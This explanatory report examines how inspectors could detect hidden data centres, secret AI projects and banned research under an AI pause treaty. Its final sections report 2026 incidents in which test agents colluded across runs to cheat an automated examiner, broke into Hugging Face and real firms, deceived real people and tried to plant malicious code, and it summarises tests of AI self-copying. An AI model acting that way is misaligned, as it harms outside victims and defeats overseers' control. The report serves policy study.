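Satellites can search for hidden data centres without the suspect's permission. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* reports that the company Planet has more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all the land on Earth every day. Private analysts used commercial images to expose China's new missile silos. Data centres are harder to recognise than silo fields because they can look like warehouses. Their cooling equipment distinguishes them, but only when they are large enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. From this they put the limit of reliable detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this estimate rests on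 one openly published analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records offer a partly independent check if the utility cooperates. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre uses nearly as much power at night as by day. But so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to work through. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. If screening wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have 300 false alarms to investigate. A state might also keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts,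 so a secret supply for a large site may be possible.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult. They say that they did not investigate concealment fully and that its potential is very uncertain. Researchers have only recently begun to examine unusual locations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether anyone could run large training jobs on the seabed and whether heat, noise or images would reveal them.

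The last two columns of the table show how much detection depends on the legal limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A site too small for satellites to identify would need about eight years or more to break that rule, so inspectors could rely mainly on searching for large buildings. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could break the rule in three days. A lower limit gives more protection against misjudging where the danger begins, but violations are far harder to see from outside. The draft also requires owners to declare any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, some 600 times below what satellites can reliably find, so enforcement has to depend on chip records and on people.

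### Money, staff, spies and surprise visits

Spending could expose a large secret project. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, not counting the building, and auditors or bank investigators might notice payments through companies with no visible business. A state that pays from its secret military budget would leave them much less evidence to find. The project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so the sudden disappearance of a few dozen well-known researchers from conferences and company payrolls would be suspicious, though not proof, since people also retire or take up legitimate secret work.

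An employee of a secret project may report it. Suppose that each employee has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 employees, the chance that at least one reports the project that year is 87%. With 20, it is 18%. Rewards and safe exile for whistleblowers would raise each employee's chance of reporting, while fear for relatives at home would lower it. Employees who believe that the project could kill everyone have a reason to report it that nuclear engineers seldom had, though a government would presumably recruit people who don't believe this.

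Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and available within a year, unlike most technical methods of verification. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the world with disinformation and noise, so that information from people matters more. It also describes how counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources, which would make good informants harder to run. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the monitored country's consent. A government with such methods could check a treaty partner, but it might be unwilling to show inspectors its evidence for fear of exposing the source.

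A challenge inspection, in which one member names an undeclared site and inspectors visit it at short notice, can settle such a suspicion. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 ordinary servers, plus cables and cooling, which nobody could clear out in an afternoon. But inspectors can visit only a few of the possible sites, so they need to know where to look. The host may also refuse or delay, and other governments must then decide how to interpret that. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997, but none used it for at least the first 25 years.

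### Combining weak methods

None of these methods is reliable enough alone, but several weak ones can add up. Suppose that inspectors have five independent means of detection, each with a 20% chance of exposing a given secret project in a year. All five miss it with probability

0.8⁵ = 0.33,

so the chance of finding it within a year is 67%. Over three years the chance of missing it falls to 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035, and the chance of finding it rises to 96%.

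The absence of findings then becomes evidence too. If a government starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, Bayes' rule gives the probability after three quiet years:

(0.2 × 0.035) / (0.2 × 0.035 + 0.8) = 0.9%.

This result is attractive because a system made of mediocre parts could give governments real confidence. But it depends almost entirely on the five methods being independent. A project that is small, well guarded and off the electricity grid is hard to find by satellite, power records or informants. Suppose one project in four can't be found by any of the five methods, while the others are easier to find than before, so that each method still has an average success rate of 20% in the first year. Or suppose all five methods depend on the same clue, such as a tip that tells analysts where to point the satellites, and succeed or fail together each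 year.

| Assumption | Found within one year | Found within three years | Chance that a project exists after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five means are independent | 67% | 96% | 0.9% |
| One project in four is beyond all five | 59% | 74% | 6% |
| All five succeed or fail together | 20% | 49% | 11% |

In the middle case, waiting longer hardly helps. The probability never falls below 5.9%, however many years pass without a detection, because the only projects left are those that the five methods can't detect. A sixth method that works differently would help more than another decade with the same five. Tests on mock projects could show whether the methods tend to miss the same projects. The figures also ignore the time available to respond. A 96% chance of discovery within three years is useful only if the project needs longer than that to become dangerous.

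### Plan A's estimate of a secret project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed estimates for hidden chips and secret projects. It assumes that China will try to cheat on the deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, summarises the search in *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips this way. The remaining 1.5% might go to a secret military project, which would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

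Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. That does not follow from a worldwide figure, because the missing 1.5% could all be China's. According to Epoch AI, China had about 9% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it kept that share, the missing chips could be about a sixth of its total.

The scenario team estimates, with an 80% confidence interval, that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate for the secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents,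 before any allowance for the chance of discovery, but the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese secret project assumes roughly 500,000. The team says that its members had different intuitions about this and that they remain substantially uncertain.

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived about a year after the start of the pause if there had been no deal, but the secret project needs about fourteen years, until roughly 2044. The scenario's explanation is that chips are a main driver of progress and the secret project has very few of them. Without the deal, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

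How long this delays a secret project depends on how strongly progress responds to computing capacity. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, the project would need 200 years to repeat one year of research by the world's 100 million research chips. Extra chips probably bring diminishing returns, so the project would lose less speed than that. The following figures for how long it would take are a simplified illustration, not the paper's model.

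| Hidden H100-equivalents | If speed grows with the square root of chips | If it grows with the cube root |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3 million (1.5% of the total) | 6 years | 3 years |

The square-root assumption happens to reproduce the scenario's result for 500,000 chips. But using the paper's median estimate of the number of chips shortens the time by six years, and a slightly different assumption about returns shortens it further. If the right comparison is one leading company with a fifth of the research chips, the square-root assumption gives only about six years even for a project with 500,000 chips. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable central guess for 500,000 chips, but a poor basis for planning if the true number might be several times higher.

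The calculation also assumes that the secret project can't copy better methods from everyone else. Plan A would make AI research public, which seems to make copying easier. But according to Plan A, the legal projects would advance mainly by adding chips, which a secret project can't copy, while the rules held back progress in methods. A critic asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the forbidden methods, and noted that by some estimates a human brain performs about as many operations as a single H100-equivalent. By that comparison, 1.5 million chips are a lot of hardware for anyone who finds an efficient way to use them. In a discussion thread about the AI Futures Project's scenario, another participant said that the American and Chinese governments could probably build larger and better-informed secret projects than any outsider. If both learned of a very efficient method,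 each could run it without the other knowing.

Other critics think these dangers are overstated. One argued that if two governments feared AI enough to sign such a deal, neither would want a secret project, that espionage would expose one with more than 70% probability, and that bombing would follow. This critic also believed that most chips break after about five years of use, which would cripple a project unable to buy more. Nobody seems to have good figures for how fast chips fail. If 10% failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 174,000 in ten years. A member of MIRI's governance team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape under MIRI's own proposal, and also expects that number to fall over time. Another commenter replied to the first critic that fear would lead countries to agree on a lower limit but would not remove the temptation to cheat,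 because each country would still gain power by slightly exceeding the limit.

How dangerous hidden chips are depends on what the rest of the world is doing. One of the scenario's authors thought a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, where legal AI systems keep advancing, but might gain a lot if everyone else had dismantled the chip industry. After ten years of a complete halt, the violator could be the only one close to superintelligence. The critic who expected bombing thought a secret project would be less dangerous after a halt, because a world without huge data centres and robot factories would leave its AI much less to seize, and the AI's attempts to build its own would be easier to notice. The author assumes that legal AI systems could contain a hostile one, while the critic assumes that a superintelligence needs visible industry before it can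 do irreversible harm. If both assumptions are wrong, inspectors would have to find the project before it finished its work, whichever plan governments had chosen.

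## Restricting research and the spread of trained models

Even if inspectors found every hidden chip, developers could keep improving AI using the legal ones, because better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow more capable models every year, unless governments also restricted the research behind this trend.

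They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could undermine the limits with little warning.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

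- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would use less electricity and so be easier to hide.

Some of this work could continue under monitoring, and the rest would be illegal. The agreement's technical body would decide which work is illegal and could change this later, for instance to cover approaches to AI that do not use neural networks. Member states would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing illegal work. If a company in one country hired a researcher in a second who operated chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery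 or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Applications are hard to separate from general methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text. It looked like a specialised application but became the basis of nearly all general-purpose models. A ban broad enough to cover such work would also restrict much of ordinary computer science, and a narrower ban could leave out the most important discoveries. As a partial remedy, the draft would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting dangerous discoveries that researchers make by accident.

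### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban, though five of them prevent or discourage violations rather than detect them. Scher leaves open which research to ban and the exact design of the body that would employ the inspectors, which might consist of officials from certain member states. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who may have ideological motives.

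Early-stage research needs little hardware, which makes it hard to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would let anyone keep 16 without inspection, so much of this research could be done on legal, unmonitored chips, even if the cap were lowered to eight.

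Testing ideas properly takes more computing power. Developers report that many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important inventions vary with scale. A researcher with 16 chips might collect dozens of promising ideas without learning which would improve a leading model.

The next table gives the main checks and Scher's opinion of them.

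| Check | How it would work | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Rewards, anonymity, and asylum for informants and their families | Among the best ways to find secret projects, and easy to start |
| Intelligence gathering | Spies, intercepted messages, records of payments and chip rentals | Equally valuable, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces than weapons programmes |
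| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials, perhaps under the home state's supervision | Easy to start |
| Search warrants | An international judge approves searches of buildings and computers | Could uncover notes and records; needs protection against tip-offs |
| Lie detection | Inspectors screen researchers and officials | Unreliable, but may suggest where to look further |
| Sting operations | Undercover agents pretend to recruit for a secret project or to rent chips for one | Lowest priority among the checks on secret projects |
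| Automated code review | An AI reads a company's code and experiment records and reports only suspected violations | Among the best checks on declared companies, if nobody can deceive the AI or bypass it |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside selected companies | High priority; American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
| Monitoring of work devices | Software records what researchers do | Useful, but may require secure offices without personal devices |
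| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions certify that no banned work is under way | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Advance registration | Researchers submit their plans before starting | Mainly prevents accidental violations; the effects of research are hard to predict |
| Tests of finished models | Inspectors look for unexplained gains in ability | Can justify an investigation but prove nothing |
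| Review of training runs | Inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in the code at declared sites | Especially valuable |
| Monitoring of model use | Software looks for banned research in users' requests and the model's answers | Strong only if it covers nearly all relevant chips |
| Approved models only | Chips refuse to run any other model | Faces serious technical obstacles; copy protection for films and music has a poor record |

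These are one researcher's informal judgements of benefits and drawbacks. They seem plausible for companies that cooperate, but nobody has tested the checks on a real or simulated research ban. Reviewing training runs could also limit what a secret project gains from its discoveries. If a small team developed a better algorithm on hidden chips, it would want a big data centre to use that algorithm in a large training run. Inspectors probably already monitor such centres and could ask where the unfamiliar method came from. They couldn't do this if the team had a large secret data centre of its own. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

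When inspectors apply weak checks to many people, false positives become a burden. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 30,000 researchers are violators, and that a lie detector catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. The list of about 3,000 suspects would include only 24 violators. Whistleblowers are more promising because they can bring specific evidence. Scher's model for rewarding them is the programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

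Criminal penalties would also discourage people and investors who might never face an inspector. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, researchers would then need 10 to 100 years to make the progress they now make in one. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, they would need about 3 to 10 years, so a ban that removed 90% of the effort would slow progress only about threefold.

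### How many people could do the research

Scher thinks inspectors could concentrate on a small population, "plausibly on the order of thousands or tens of thousands" according to the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate the number of technical staff at 5,000. They added up the contributors named in the announcements of six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, got 2,708, and then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

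The smaller numbers count the people who build leading models now, not everyone who could. Contributor lists include people whose work others could easily take over, and leave out capable researchers at universities and smaller companies. Students could also learn the skills during a ban that lasted decades. The estimate is a reasonable guide to who could continue the present line of research, which depends on experience with very large training runs. Nobody knows what skills it would take to discover a completely different approach, so the estimate is a poor guide to who might do so. Counting people will also reveal little if AI systems come to do most of the research.

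The number of interviewers an inspection program needs depends on how many people it covers. Interviewing 30,000 researchers once a year would mean about 120 interviews each working day, which 60 interviewers could handle at two a day each. Covering ten million people on the same schedule would require 20,000 interviewers and would amount to mass surveillance of an entire profession.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but a few thousand salaries would still be a small expense for the states involved.

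### What earlier secrecy laws achieved

American law already treats some research as secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers information about making nuclear weapons and their materials, even if a private citizen works it out without using government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid inventors to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application. Scher and colleagues report that officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography, the science of codes. Until 1996, the government also controlled cryptography exports as if cryptography were a weapon.

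Nuclear secrecy failed quickly against another major power. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The secrecy itself had also revealed the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, rival governments could draw a similar conclusion.

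Outsiders could soon work out the basic design too. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret documents to design a nuclear bomb, and by 1967 they had produced a credible design. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others had published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech. Many engineering details remain secret, which probably makes a bomb harder to build, but the main obstacle has been obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

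Cryptography has no such material obstacle. Employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented a method that lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, but this did not stop American academics from discovering the same principle on their own and publishing it in 1976.

AI is somewhere between these cases. Training a leading model requires scarce chips, much as a bomb requires scarce material, but testing a new algorithm may take only a few chips. Textbooks and public code already explain how today's models work. Secrecy could now cover only the latest methods and later discoveries, which Scher notes are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He expects secrecy to delay violators at first, but not to provide continuing assurance that they haven't caught up.

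### Why trained models are harder to contain than chips

A finished model is easier to move than the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable disk. A thief with a gigabit internet connection could copy it in a little over two hours. Inspectors can detect a stolen chip by counting the chips that remain, but they can't detect a copied model this way because the original stays in place.

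Developers can protect parameters by keeping them inside a few secure buildings and limiting how much data can leave. Plan A would allow about one megabyte a second out of each research site. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take all of the site's outgoing capacity for nearly 12 days. Everything that left would appear in a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the data and send it much more slowly. But companies do not work under such limits now, and Scher thinks their security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Sharing parameters is risky even when access is restricted. In 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

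Theft is often unnecessary because many developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a special purpose and study how it works. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who discovers a danger after publication therefore cannot monitor users, repair the safeguards or recall the copies. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models hardly interfered with its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the testers usually only had to ask again a few times.

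Openness can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot change its defences that fast. The defensive argument is reasonable for models whose attacks people can survive, but it is not a reason to publish one that could lead to an unaligned superintelligence.

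### How far open-weight models trail

In 2026, several groups measured how long published models take to match the best closed ones, whose parameters the developers keep private. Epoch AI compared general ability using an index that combines many tests. AISI tested specific hacking skills and simulated attacks on whole computer networks. Lyptus Research also studied hacking, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a further result from October.

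| Comparison | Period or date | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Specific hacking skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking tasks, Lyptus Research | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so its results suggest that open-weight models are catching up. But Epoch AI's figure for the lag in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Public tests may also understate the lag, because developers can prepare their models for those tests. Comparisons on private tests suggest a lag almost twice as long. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether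 open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

The lag is roughly the time governments would have to impose a ban after the first dangerous closed model is built and before one of similar ability is published. During that time, governments could order the dangerous copies locked up or deleted, because a few companies would hold them all. After publication, anyone might have a copy. With a lag of four to seven months, governments would have little time to agree on anything. The draft agreement would give them 120 days just to compile their chip registers, about as long as the shortest estimates of the lag.

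A ban imposed before the dangerous stage would stop developers from publishing larger new models, but it could not remove models already in circulation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which its Chinese developer published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is almost six times the draft's limit for new models, so a secret project could start with a model it would not be allowed to train. The project would not always need special hardware to run a published model, either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

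Governments would also have to protect the closed models that existed when the ban began. Those would be several months ahead of anything available to the public, and a single leak could permanently end that lead. Current American policy does little to restrict the publication of models, since the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

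### Open research or secret research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would protect model parameters but make nearly everything else public. Anyone could read the code and results of the leading companies and pay to run experiments on their models. The United States and China would watch each other's research and agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous.

Such openness would make violations at legal sites much easier to find. Planned Obsolescence, written by an employee of METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of AI models, describes how hard outside scrutiny is at present. For a recent report, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wished. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. A friend of the writer compared this to checking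 a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Under full transparency, outsiders could look for themselves, and rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to report a violation.

The drawback is that secret projects could read the same research. Plan A very roughly estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak under three arrangements.

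| Arrangement | Share of progress that would leak |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | about 67% |
| Researchers work at guarded sites but go home, and auditors publish edited reports | about 47% |
| Researchers stay at the sites and cannot communicate with anyone outside | about 14% |

On these figures, ordinary secrecy would bring only a modest benefit, because researchers would still know the main ideas when they left work. Stopping most leaks would require isolating researchers for years, which few would accept. Plan A, written by people who say they are not security experts, therefore accepts the leaks and tries to limit how many new algorithms anyone develops. It also expects companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if competitors can use every discovery immediately.

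One critic of Plan A thinks it forgoes the most effective way to slow AI development. Researchers have usually published their breakthroughs, including the transformer, and others have built on them. The critic would make it a crime to share advanced methods with anyone who lacks a security clearance, and sees the resulting slowdown as the main benefit. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. If only the United States imposed them, China might also respond by investing more in its own research.

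The case for publishing AI research depends on whether governments allow work on more capable AI to continue. If they do, publication helps outsiders check legal projects but also gives illegal ones new methods. If governments stop this work, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, there are fewer new methods to leak, and most of the permitted research could be public without helping a violator. Accidental discoveries would remain a problem, because publishing one would alert inspectors to the new method but also teach it to secret projects.

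### The objection from scientific freedom

A research ban would punish people for experiments, lessons and publications that had harmed nobody. It could also stop work that would have cured diseases or made AI safer, since nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of his checks to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. This risk is low for whistleblower protection but high for software that records everything a researcher does.

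Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, progress in algorithms would keep reducing the computation a dangerous model requires until ordinary home computers were enough. Governments would then have to monitor everyone's computer, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. On this view, restricting research in one narrow field would prevent a much wider intrusion into people's private lives.

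This is a strong reply to anyone who already supports limits on chips, because those limits would not last without some control over research. It gives less assurance that the restrictions would stay narrow. Scher and colleagues themselves say the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI, and the history of the transformer suggests that officials would often have to choose between stopping useful work and missing a dangerous discovery.

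Scientists have sometimes accepted such limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, including some with highly dangerous microbes. Regulators relaxed the resulting rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. AI researchers might accept a ban more readily if it could end the same way. But biologists could learn from small, contained experiments, whereas a small AI model may reveal little about how a superintelligence trained by the same method would behave.

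## AI systems as violators

The controls described so far target people, who buy chips, hire staff and publish papers. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own, could break the same rules with little or no human involvement. It could do the research for a secret project. It could act against its operator's instructions, for example by taking over computers it has no permission to use. It could also help design a more capable successor inside a data centre that inspectors have approved.

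If a person directs an AI agent to break the rules, the police can arrest that person. But when an agent acts against its instructions, no person has planned a violation, so informants have no plan to report and auditors have no purchase to question. Unauthorised work at a declared site would run on chips already in the register, and the owner could declare in good faith that the site was following the rules. If agents also kept the site's records, inspectors would have to doubt those too.

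### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had attacked real computer systems or people during tests of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the largest case, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, intending each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises can't be solved within the rules. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one of them found a way to leave messages for the others. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700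 of them had joined the attack.

The agents' written reasoning, the only evidence of what they "wanted" or "believed", contains little about escape or power. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they expected an automated examiner to read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool it. They were apparently wrong about the examiner, and could have got full marks by handing in the answers. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

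OpenAI had already interrupted similar behaviour once. Heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later the company replaced the system the agents had been using, which erased their messages. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July, and some were communicating again within a day. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

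The same article quotes Stuart Russell, who said in November that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that part of the incident. It may matter more for a prevention mechanism than the attack on Hugging Face does, because an owner who has lost control of a declared site cannot give inspectors reliable records.

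The breaches that Anthropic found had a different cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April. The instructions told the company's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. Three versions of the model then responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

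- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility and then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped.

Anthropic finds the pattern encouraging, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it,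 but the volunteer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

| Case | Conditions of the test | Scale | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers and copied private data |
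| Anthropic | Claude had internet access by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | Claude broke into three organisations; its malicious software ran on 15 real computers |
| AISI | Internet access on and filters off, both deliberately | 10 of 122 runs | Agents deceived and targeted real people; AISI found no resulting harm |

None of the three disclosures describes an agent that tried to build a more capable AI or to keep itself running indefinitely. In its six runs, Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. AISI's agents did not try to break out of the isolated test environment, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. All the tests asked models to hack something, so the results cannot show how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same.

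Wijk and colleagues did not explain what caused the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how it arose in training. They had six days at the company, which could remove confidential information from their report, and they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. The Decoder reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data.

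### Whether punishment deters an AI

Treaties bind governments, sanctions cost states and companies money, and prison takes away years of a person's life. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent to lose. The law can still influence it through its operator, since a company facing a ruinous fine for its agents' actions has a reason to contain them. Liability would help most when a violation results from carelessness, as with Anthropic's open connection. It would not help if the operator had lost control of the agent, or if a copy were running on stolen computers with no operator.

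Governments could threaten to switch off, delete or retrain the AI itself. The threat would work only if this would frustrate the system's goals, the system expected to be caught, and it would do better by obeying than by taking the risk. Copies also weaken the threat, because an agent loses little when its own run ends if its copies will carry on with the same task. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

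In the same incident, the agents on the message board did not give up cheating even though they expected an examiner. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their work. The agents risked just a low score, which is only loosely comparable to criminal punishment, but the incident suggests that an AI threatened with inspection could learn to hide its violations.

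Telling an agent that it will hurt somebody may not stop it either. In follow-up experiments, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the attempted attack on the software project and let it continue. Adding that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make the model attack less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model could agree that an attack would be harmful and still carry it out.

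When agents stopped, it was because of their training or because something blocked them. Anthropic's research model gave up without being prompted, and Hugging Face cancelled the passwords the attackers were using. Penalties may reduce attempts by people, but to prevent attempts that start with an AI, a mechanism has to rely on alignment, limited access to computers, and perhaps other AI systems as guards.

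### Copying without permission

An agent that could copy itself to new computers would be much harder to stop, since ending one run would no longer be enough. *RepliBench*, a test suite from the AI Security Institute, splits this ability into four parts: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing the model there, and keeping access for a long time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations. The institute reports that two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

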